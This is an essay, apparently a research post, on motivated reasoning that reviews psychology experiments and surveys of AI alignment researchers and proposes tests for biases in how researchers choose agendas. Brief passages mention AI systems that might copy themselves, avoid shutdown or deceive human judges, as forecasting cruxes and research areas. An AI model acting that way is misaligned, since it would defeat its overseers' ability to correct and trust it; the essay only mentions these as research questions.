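C. S. Lewis's rule that one should refute a view before explaining why someone holds it matters least when the view is one's own. A researcher who wonders whether she is avoiding politics isn't dodging anybody's argument, and she has more evidence about her motives than her critics do, though perhaps less than she thinks. Ballantyne warns that arguing against one's own first judgement, a common exercise, can leave people surer that they were right. He is more hopeful about motives that compete with the wish to seem unbiased. Parents readily admit that they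 favour their own children, perhaps because they would rather be good parents than neutral ones. He wonders whether a strong enough wish to see things as they are could make other biases as easy to admit, but concedes that this may be wishful thinking.

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one commenter argued that the hard parts of alignment call for independence, creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years, more than for the raw intelligence of a physics postdoc. Another replied that they felt a strong emotional pull to want this to be true, and also a pull in the opposite direction. They said they hadn't yet seen promising work from people with these traits who weren't also visibly very clever, and asked for more explicit reasons.

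## How experiments separate motivated reasoning from honest disagreement

A researcher who notices that she wants a certain conclusion still can't tell how much the wish has shifted her judgement. Psychologists have tried for decades to measure such shifts in other people. At first, many assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that the results of every experiment on the subject could also be explained by participants having started out with different beliefs.

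### What a wish can do

Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and argued that wishes affect reasoning within limits. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". The wish affects which memories and rules come to mind. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember her successes more readily than her failures, then devise a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted the opposite conclusion.

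Careful reading doesn't prevent motivated reasoning. Kunda and a colleague had people read a detailed account of a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result, such as heavy caffeine users who read that caffeine made the disease worse, listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods less sound. But they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so they were evidently paying attention.

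If Kunda is right, people's wishes should influence their conclusions more when they are clever and when they lack feedback. A clever person can build a plausible case for more conclusions, and a case that no result contradicts can stay plausible for years. Both conditions apply to theorists who work on AI systems that nobody has built yet and to people who forecast what a treaty would achieve.

Some evidence suggests that clear facts leave less room for motivated reasoning. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, Onishi (2026) studied a British survey that was under way when a video about Partygate, the scandal over parties in Downing Street during lockdown, unexpectedly came out. Even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower afterwards.

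Expecting to defend a judgement can also make people more careful. In several of the experiments Kunda reviewed, participants who expected to justify their judgements to others made fewer common errors, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to do so. But those participants had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so the result may not apply to a researcher who badly wants her own agenda to work.

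### Two honest readers of the same study

In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting that it deterred crime and one suggesting that it didn't. Each group was more critical of the methods of the study that contradicted its view. This looks like motivated reasoning, but Kunda concedes that each group may simply have found that study less plausible because of what its members already believed.

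A calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose Ruth, the invented company researcher, is 80% confident that a training method makes models more honest, and Carol is 20% confident. Both read a study of it. Both think there is a 70% chance that the study is sound, in which case its result is correct, and a 30% chance that it is so flawed that its result is no better than a coin toss. The study reports that the method works. Ruth should now put the chance that the study is sound at

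(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79,

or 79%. The same sum for Carol, with 0.2 in place of 0.8, gives 48%. If the study had reported that the method fails, the two figures would change places.

So each of them trusts the study more when it agrees with her, although neither prefers a particular conclusion. Both also learn from the study, and Carol's confidence in the method should rise from 20% to 59%. If her confidence didn't change at all, that would be a better sign that something was wrong than her greater trust in a study that agrees with her.

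If Ruth judges the evidence for lobbying more harshly than the evidence for her own work, this may be because she dreads politics, or because she honestly concluded years ago that lobbying rarely achieves much.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects two of the standard designs. In one, everyone reads about identical methods, but the researchers vary whether the conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, everyone reads identical information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what the reader already believes, and changing the party changes how reliable the source seems. Any difference in the answers could come from those changes instead of from what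 readers want to be true.

One early experiment partly separated motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. Men and women presumably have similar beliefs about caffeine, so prior beliefs don't easily explain why the difference appeared only among women. It also appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

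### Trust in news

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to remove almost all of the difference in prior beliefs. His participants first guessed the answers to factual questions. In one question, they were given the American rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, which was 54 per million, and were asked for the rate in 2016. Thaler rewarded participants for giving the median of their beliefs, the figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

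A computer then chose one of two sources at random. True News always correctly reported whether the answer was above or below the participant's guess, and Fake News always reported the opposite. Participants saw the message but not its source, and estimated the chance that it came from True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and a Democrat guesses 50, and both read that the answer is greater than their guess. The Republican thinks that there is a 50% chance that the answer is above 60. From her point of view, True News and Fake News were equally likely to send this message, so if she began with even odds between the two sources, the chance that it came from True News is

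(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The Republican learns nothing about the source from her message. Neither does the Democrat, because his message is about 50 and he thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50. If both had read that the answer was above 55, the Republican would have had an honest reason to trust the message more, since someone who is 80% sure that the answer is above 55 should give that message an 80% chance of being true. Fitting each message to the reader's own guess removes that reason, so if people still put more trust in the messages they like, their prior beliefs can't explain it.

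Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Of the 1,300 who finished, 987 passed his attention checks, and his main results come from the 897 who preferred one of the two main American parties. Participants earned $3 and a chance of a $10 bonus, and the chance rose with their accuracy.

On average, they rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among people with stronger party preferences. Thaler also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted messages about these questions less than messages that suited their party and more than messages that didn't, so they seem to have both welcomed good news and resisted bad news.

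Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics, but not on the neutral ones. Fake News messages always pointed them further from the right answer. Thaler's explanation is that past wishful thinking had already pushed their guesses in the direction they liked. Ruth's prior beliefs may also have come from earlier wishes, so pointing to them does not necessarily excuse her.

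Confusion about what a median is probably doesn't explain the result, because it held among participants whose guesses lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they gave. Participants also seem to have believed what they said, rather than just cheering for their party. Half of them could revise their guesses after reading the message, and they moved more readily in the direction their party would like. A second experiment a year later, with new participants, gave the same main results.

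A gap of 9 points is modest. Centred on 50%, it runs from 45.5% to 54.5%, so people give a welcome message about 1.2 times the odds they should. But small biases can add up. If wishful thinking multiplied a researcher's odds by 1.2 each time she read a neutral paper, ten papers would raise her confidence from 50% to 86%. Thaler's short experiment can't show whether biases accumulate like this over a career.

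### Learning the evidence before the side

Few real arguments tell us that the truth is above or below our own best guess. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) presents a test designed to work with ordinary political information, based on the order in which people learn things. Suppose an honest reader starts with even odds that a policy is good, and that an endorsement doubles the odds and a supporting argument triples them. She ends at 6 to 1 whichever she reads first. But if the endorsement makes her want the policy to be good, she may judge an argument she reads afterwards less critically, and the order will then affect her final odds.

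In the first experiment, Americans evaluated arguments about real ballot propositions. Some learned which party's politicians supported each proposition before reading the arguments, and others learned it afterwards. Participants rated arguments that matched their existing opinions as more persuasive, as many earlier studies had found. But the order made no difference, which suggests that party loyalty wasn't changing how they read the arguments.

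In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

The first result seems to conflict with Thaler's, since he found an effect of party loyalty. This may be because Little and Nunnari chose propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, so their participants may not have cared much which party was right. They tentatively conclude that arguing matters more than partisanship, and that motivated reasoning may be most common among politicians and activists. By the same logic, a researcher who has publicly defended an agenda for years may be more prone to motivated reasoning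 than one who quietly prefers it. A campaigner who reads each new paper to use it in the next meeting may be too.

### The bias blind spot

People who accuse their opponents of motivated reasoning are usually confident that they would notice it in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Another class rated themselves below their own classmates, by 5.05 to 5.85, which can't be explained by Stanford students being less biased than most people. They did not claim to be better than their classmates about procrastination or fear of public speaking. People can hardly help noticing those failings in themselves, whereas a biased judgement feels like any other judgement.

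Telling people about a bias didn't help them much to see it in themselves. In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 (87%) rated themselves better than average. Pronin and colleagues then explained that most people do this, and asked how accurate the ratings had been. Only 19 of the 79 said they had been too generous to themselves, and ten thought they had been too modest. If "average" means the midpoint of the group, at most 45 of the 91 could have been above it, so at least 34 of the 79 were wrong.

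A third study is closest to the alignment dispute. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence", and the experimenter told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid. Pronin and colleagues asked the students in these pairs to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On average, they rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57. Most of the difference came from the students with good scores, who could easily see why someone with a bad score would call the test worthless.

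These students were often right about their partners, who did tend to favour whatever made them look good, but they were wrong to make an exception for themselves. So the blind spot doesn't show that the accusations in the alignment dispute are false, and a theorist and an interpretability researcher could each be right about the other. But neither can use their own feeling of being unbiased as evidence that they are. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, as Ballantyne does, that people see others as biased partly because those others disagree with them, so the accusations are weak evidence too.

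### Whether intelligence or expertise helps

For some years the best-known view was that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse. Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people an easily misread table of results from an invented study of either a skin cream or gun control. Suppose crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned concealed handguns, and in 45 of 50 cities that didn't. The first number is larger, but the rates are 75% and 90%, so the cities without a ban did better. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly, but they lost this advantage when the correct reading of the gun control table went against their politics. Kahan's team concluded that people use their ability to defend their side.

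The result has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. They then ran their own replication with 2,355 Americans and five political issues, after checking with one of the original researchers that the sample was representative enough. People who were better with numbers were more accurate, and by the same amount whether or not the correct answer fit their politics.

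People at every level of ability were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. After Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for what people already believed about the policy, the gap was still 8.1 points. Some studies find no gap. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* used the same kind of table with 1,114 people and questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

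Clearer information seems to reduce bias more than effort does. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026), information about a policy made people rely less on their party's position, but thinking harder alone did not.

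These results are mildly reassuring about clever researchers, but less so about those who get little feedback. The tables had a right answer that people who were good with numbers could find, but nobody can settle how superintelligence will behave by calculating percentages. In a dispute like that, able researchers may use their skill to build cases for the conclusions they want, as Kunda's account would predict. We can't tell from the failed replications whether they do.

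The evidence on professional researchers is thinner. One project gave 71 teams of researchers the same data and the same question, and let them choose their methods. Dolan (2026), in *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results*, reports that their conclusions tended to match their existing political views. Expertise clearly didn't make the researchers agree. But their politics weren't randomly assigned, and may reflect an honest reading of earlier studies. *Bias Induced By a Researcher's Political Ideology* (2025), an abstract about the same project, mentions the researchers' prior beliefs and their policy preferences together, and the design can't easily separate the two.

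### What a valid test needs

To show motivated reasoning in a group of researchers, such as economists who study the minimum wage, an experiment should meet the following conditions.

1. The experimenter must say beforehand which answer each economist wants, and must have grounds for this besides the economist's current opinion. A paid post at a trade union or an employers' federation would do. If we infer the wish from the opinion, every opinion will look like wishful thinking.

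2. There must be a standard for what an honest reasoner would do. Thaler knew that his messages should leave people's trust unchanged, and Little and Nunnari knew that order shouldn't matter. Simply finding that economists at trade unions and employers' federations disagree about a study meets no such standard.

3. Differences in prior belief must not be able to produce the same result. The experimenter can fit the evidence to each economist's own best guess, or assign the motive at random. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing*, argues that only changing the motive itself will do, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Telling people which side they must argue comes close, but it also gives them a practical reason to look for useful points.

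4. The same economists should answer some questions on which they have nothing at stake. Otherwise ordinary mistakes, such as trusting every message too much, could pass for bias.

5. Accuracy should pay, and the experimenter should check whether people act on the answers they give. An economist may repeat her employer's position out of loyalty without believing it.

6. Both sides must take the same test, including whoever made the accusation, and the group must be large enough. Thirty economists answering as many questions as Thaler's participants did would probably reveal a gap of 9 points, if their answers varied about as much as his participants' did. They would probably not reveal a gap of 4, so finding nothing in a group that small would not show that its members were unbiased.

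## What is known about alignment researchers, and what would test each charge

Most of what we know about alignment researchers comes from surveys. Surveys can show whether researchers hold the opinions their critics attribute to them, but rarely why. The opinions are still worth checking before the motives, because some of the charges describe views that few researchers seem to hold.

### What about 125 researchers said in 2024

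In the spring of 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, say they recruited nearly all of them by posting on the forum LessWrong. The company gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. The donations totalled $3,720, which covers 93 respondents, and the money for 37 of them went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was in doubt. One respondent said afterwards that they had heard about the survey through the camp, had strongly wanted the donation, and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher.

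The sample may contain more beginners than the field does. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been involved for less than two years. But 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research.

The survey began with questions about background, personality, moral values and attitude to risk. Respondents then rated statements about alignment on a five-point scale and guessed how the community would rate them. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by other prosaic work, plans to have AI solve the problem, and finally theory. They guessed this ranking accurately. They generally doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Over 60%, which Berg and colleagues call roughly two-thirds, supported pausing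 or dramatically slowing AI development.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress in them is tangible, measurable and prestigious. This is close to John Wentworth's charge of streetlighting, but the survey can't confirm it because it covered which directions respondents found promising, but not why. Berg and colleagues also say they favour neglected approaches, which would probably all count as theory. The respondents' pessimism about the field fits this suspicion, but someone could doubt that interpretability will be enough and still find theory less promising.

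Berg and colleagues also tried to predict each respondent's opinions from the personality and moral scores, with a program that combines many simple decision rules. For opinions about a pause, the program relied most on how much the respondent valued liberty, meaning individual freedom and resistance to government control. The paper doesn't report the direction of the effect. If respondents who valued liberty most were least keen on a pause, some of the reluctance that campaigners attribute to awkwardness would come from political principle. That wouldn't discredit the respondents' opinion, because a moral value can be a good reason to oppose a policy.

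### Later surveys

The survey responses from 2024 are out of date. For example, most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked fewer people more detailed questions. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 rated areas of technical safety research between December 2024 and March 2025. They said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. These ratings separate importance from tractability, which Wentworth thinks researchers confuse.

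| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
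| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they act on) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (dissecting a network's inner workings) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

With so few raters, one person's opinion can move an average a long way. The definition of severe harm, more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, also favours nearer dangers over the ones that theorists worry about. Still, the raters' general preference for evaluations over theory matches AE Studio's result. The low score for circuit analysis is surprising, since interpretability is supposed to be fashionable. The raters disagreed about circuit analysis more than about almost any other area.

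Neither survey asked whether the field should do less technical work and more politics. In a February 2026 survey before a summit for leaders of work on existential risk, 58 attendees each chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked highest, and only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow circle. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of respondents in a survey of AI researchers more generally favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

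CaML, a group that wants AI to care about all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers and a larger number of forum readers. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* is weaker evidence about the field than its title suggests, because about half of the 14 specialised in animal welfare, digital minds or the risk of vast suffering. Of the forum readers, 84% expected deceptive AI systems to be able to hide from interpretability tools, while the researchers were split. It would be awkward if the people who expect this were also the most enthusiastic about interpretability, but the poll doesn't show whether they were.

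### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Another way to study a disagreement is to have the two sides work on it together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran one in April and May 2023 and published the results as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists who thought AI might well destroy humanity or end civilisation by 2100. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were specialists.

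The participants had eight weeks to read, make forecasts and argue online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

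Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't come simply from a failure to listen. Different expectations about the years to 2030 didn't explain most of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

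Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of AI doing humanity severe harm in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans, a cleverer species, arrived on their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Agent-foundations researchers and experimenters differ over evidence in much the same way.

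None of this shows whether anyone engaged in motivated reasoning, since two honest people with very different starting points can hear the same arguments for eight weeks and stay far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible explanation, but didn't measure it. It noticed that both groups considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. That might be conformity, but the institute thinks it is more likely to be sensible trust in people who reason well. It also suspects that the groups differed in personality, since the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines.

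The participants were also arguing about how dangerous AI is, not what to do about it. Wentworth and the researchers he criticises might all have been in the concerned group. A test of how people choose alignment agendas would need a similar project with people who already agree about the danger, such as theorists, interpretability researchers and campaigners.

Stubbornness in an adversarial collaboration would not prove bias, because scholars rarely give up their theories in these projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some pairs do converge, as Herd and cousin_it (2026) did in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged private drafts about alignment research and activism,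 revised them in reply to each other, and ended up much closer. An earlier debate between the same two had not brought them together in this way, so convergence seems to depend on the subject as well as the people.

Collaboration between opponents may be more useful for designing tests than for changing minds. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid, for instance in responding less to evidence, agreed on two studies with 6,181 Americans in all and registered their plans beforehand. If Wentworth and an interpretability researcher agreed on a test of streetlighting in this way, the loser couldn't easily blame the design. They should also check what they disagree about, because there is no point in looking for a motive if the dispute turns out to be about the meaning of "alignment". *Why They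 Disagree*, a working paper on podcast interviews about AI risk, sorts disagreements by whether the disputed premises concern definitions, facts, causes or morals.

### Two proofs of one theorem

The charge of elegance is that theorists mistake beauty for usefulness. If they do, making a result more beautiful should make them think it is more useful.

One test would be to have mathematicians outside the field rate 40 anonymized summaries of alignment research for beauty, and have alignment theorists rate the same summaries for usefulness. But if the two ratings matched, Tsvi could reply that beauty is a good guide to usefulness, and the test couldn't show that he was wrong.

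A better test would vary the elegance of the proof and keep the theorem the same. Researchers write two correct proofs of one theorem about AI agents, one short and surprising, the other long and split into many separate cases. Each theorist sees one proof, chosen at random, with a note that a computer has checked it, and rates how much the theorem, as opposed to the proof, would help to make AI safe. The theorem is equally useful whichever proof they saw, so the average ratings should be the same. Both versions should have the same introduction and statement of the theorem, or theorists might prefer the elegant one because they understood it better. Empirical researchers could take the same test with a tidy and an untidy account of one experiment.

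The existing evidence is mildly against the charge. Theory came last in AE Studio's survey, so most of the field can't be choosing its work for elegance. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, respondents chose the subjects they had expertise in, and those who rated decision theory and embedded agency gave them middling marks. People who had talked themselves into the importance of a beautiful subject would presumably have given it higher marks. However, the subjects were broad categories, so some of these raters may work on something else in the same category.

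AE Studio found one trait linked to enthusiasm for theory. Respondents who preferred smaller, earlier payments to larger, later ones tended to find theory more promising, with a correlation of 0.19. That accounts for less than 4% of the variation in respondents' views of theory, and anyone who checks enough traits will find a similar correlation by chance. Berg and colleagues also guess that alignment researchers' openness to ideas is more about truth than beauty. Their survey didn't measure the two separately, but a repeat could do so and test whether respondents drawn more to beauty favour theory.

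### An invitation to meet a politician

Researchers who support a pause may still dread asking a politician for one. Most of AE Studio's respondents supported a pause, and the leaders who answered the 2026 summit survey wanted more advocacy, so it would be hard to argue that the field regards politics as hopeless. But Gabriel Alfour's complaint is about what people do, and neither survey asked respondents whether they had ever contacted a politician.

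To rule out differences in pay as an explanation, a funder could describe two posts with the same salary, location and length of contract. Both would involve writing about AI policy, but one would also involve two days a week of meetings with lawmakers. Researchers would say how much extra pay they would want for the post with meetings, as life scientists did for restrictions on publishing in Sauermann and Roach's study. If most wanted little or nothing, that would count against the charge. If they wanted a lot, that would show that they dislike the work, but it would not by itself be evidence of bias.

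To find bias, we would have to see the dislike affect their judgement. Suppose every participant reads the same plan for a campaign to regulate AI and estimates its chance of success. Half of them learn before estimating that the organisers will ask them to meet their representative next month, and the other half learn this afterwards. One extra volunteer makes almost no difference to the campaign's chances, so the two groups' estimates should be about equal. If those who already know about the request give lower estimates, they are probably looking for a reason to decline it.

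The same people could also consider an invitation to spend a month on a technical project outside their expertise. If they became equally pessimistic about that project, they would be avoiding unfamiliar work in general. Campaigners should take part too, because being asked to do mathematics may lead some of them to find reasons why it can't help.

AE Studio's result about liberty suggests asking whether people object more to a pause that governments enforce than to one that companies agree on among themselves. Someone who dislikes state power should object more to the government pause, but dreading meetings gives no reason to prefer either if a campaigner would have to arrange meetings for both.

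### Stopping rules

Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated ELK, the hard problem in Wentworth's story, slightly more important and slightly less tractable than debate, the easy one. The differences are too small to mean much. But across the survey, respondents were willing to describe areas as both important and hard to make progress in, including several in computer security. They don't seem to think a problem matters just because it's tractable. A researcher who agrees that ELK matters more but works on debate because she can make progress on it is making an ordinary trade-off.

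Researchers are streetlighting, in Wentworth's sense, if they keep working on an easy problem whatever happens and adjust their reasons for doing so. One test is to ask them to write a stopping rule before they begin and leave it with someone else. The rule has to be about the hard problem. If Bob, who works on debate, promises to stop when debate research ceases to make progress, he will never have to stop, because there is always some progress to make. He might instead promise to stop if, within two years, debate hasn't helped human judges catch a model trained to deceive them in ways they couldn't detect alone. Wentworth, or someone who shares his doubts, should agree beforehand that this result would count.

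Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all researchers are flinching from the hard problem. When their rule requires them to stop, 20% of those who are flinching do so, compared with 70% of the others. Out of 100 researchers, 40 who are flinching and 15 who aren't will carry on, so someone who carries on has a 40/55, or 73%, chance of flinching. Checking whether researchers follow their rule is therefore far more informative than checking whether Carol has a new argument ready. It isn't conclusive, because research sometimes shows that the rule was a poor one. A researcher who thinks so should explain why to the person who holds the rule, who can judge whether the explanation relies on something new.

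Theorists need stopping rules at least as much, since they get less feedback. Paul Christiano came close to writing one when he said that if his centre's approach is going to fail, researchers could find out within 6 to 12 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admitted failure in 2020, which shows that theorists can give up a favourite programme, but we would learn more from this if we knew what stopping rule the institute had set in 2017.

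### A budget fixed by a coin toss

Status-quo bias is hard to isolate in alignment because the present arrangement may be the best one, or funders may reasonably assume that their predecessors had good reasons for it. An experiment can rule out both explanations by using an invented field.

An experiment could test grantmakers for status-quo bias by having them recommend a budget for two research programmes, A and B, on an imaginary disease. Half are told that A currently gets 80% of the money, and half that B does. All are told that a coin toss decided which programme got the larger share and that moving money costs nothing. The current split is therefore no evidence of which programme is better, and the two groups should recommend the same budgets on average. If each group leans towards the split it was shown, that is status-quo bias. The same grantmakers could then answer reversal-test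 questions about both cutting and increasing the funding of real moonshot agendas. This would show whether those who leaned most towards the existing split are also the ones who can't explain why their own budget is about right.

Testing for a dislike of long odds requires a separate question. The same grantmakers could choose between a 60% chance of cutting the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 4% chance of cutting it by 15 points. Both cut the risk by 0.6 points on average. Someone who consistently chooses the first prefers better odds to a larger possible reduction, and we can measure how strongly by raising the 4% until they switch. They have to take the stated odds as given, so that distrust of optimistic researchers can't explain their choices.

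Fewer than 15% of AE Studio's respondents scored as strongly inclined to take risks, and Berg and colleagues worry that caution and sensitivity to bad news may keep people from bold research. But the questions were about personal risks, and someone who avoids those might still be happy to fund research that is likely to fail. The respondents also said that current research left out many plausible approaches, which people attached to the status quo would be unlikely to say.

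### Applicants who narrowly miss a job

People at AI companies have different opinions about AI from the general public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. But a single survey can't show whether the staff believed this before Anthropic hired them, learned it from the models they work with, or absorbed it from their colleagues.

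To test whether working at an AI company changes people's views, someone outside the companies could question applicants for safety jobs before they know the outcome, and again a year later. The best comparison is between those who barely got a job and those who barely missed one, since the two groups should be similar. Suppose both groups initially put the chance that companies can safely race to build superintelligence at 40% on average. A year later, those who joined say 55% and those who missed out say 47%. News about AI presumably moved both groups by about 7 points, and working at a company accounts for the other 8. If individual changes typically vary by about 20 points, 100 people in each group would be enough to distinguish an 8-point gap from chance, but not a 3-point gap.

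The 8 points might still reflect insiders' knowledge. As with Joe Carlsmith's later opinions, a shift would be stronger evidence of bias on questions where insiders have no advantage, so the survey should include some. Applicants might also give the answers they think a future employer wants, so the companies must never see them.

Company employees have said many things that their employers might not like. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This is some evidence against deference, though not very strong, because the statement asks for the means to slow down and doesn't ask any company to do so. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so junior staff there are unlikely to have seen signing as rebellion.

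Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, took a greater risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly supported him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. This was weeks before the company hoped to go public. It is hard to see this as deference to his employer, though some people called it marketing. When critics like Coxon resign, a survey of the remaining staff will also show more agreement with the company than one that included them.

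### Theorists after AI learned to prove theorems

In 2026 AI systems proved many famous mathematical results. This created a natural experiment on theorists' motives, because AI took over much of the work of proving theorems while the answers remained as valuable as before. Nobody has yet used it to test those motives, but the predictions are fairly clear.

A theorist who mainly wants to know how to make AI safe should hand over every proof she can to AI and spend her time on definitions, on which theorems are worth having, and on whether they apply to real systems. She might also think better of her agenda than before, since it may now take months instead of decades. A theorist who mainly enjoys proving things has lost much of what attracted him to the work. We expect him to keep proving things by hand, move towards whatever AI still does badly, or leave for another source of puzzles. If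 he stays, he may also come up with new reasons why it matters that a human finds the proof.

One could test this by asking theorists whether, for a lemma they need now, they would rather get a correct proof with a clear explanation tonight or spend three months finding one themselves. The explanation matters because a theorist might reasonably refuse a proof she couldn't learn anything from. Anyone who still prefers the three months is giving up time for the pleasure of finding the proof, much as the biologists Scott Stern studied accepted lower salaries. Some will say they need the practice, which one can check by asking whether they would hand over the next ten lemmas as well.

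Experimenters face a similar change. Sacher and colleagues found that over half of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. An interpretability researcher who loves taking networks apart could choose between getting an analysis from an AI the same day and spending three months doing it by hand.

Theorists' career moves will be harder to interpret. In a 2026 forum discussion, a mathematician described colleagues who felt that their life's work no longer mattered, and said that some of the best were leaving for AI companies without having thought about the dangers for five minutes. A theorist who leaves alignment for one of those companies may want money, or may have lost interest now that AI does the proofs. But the same progress in AI has left less time for slow research, so someone who only ever wanted the answers might leave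 theory too. Where theorists go should be better evidence of their motives than whether they leave. If they move to a branch of mathematics that AI hasn't yet reached, a love of proofs would be the only easy explanation, but it would be difficult to explain a move to ControlAI that way.

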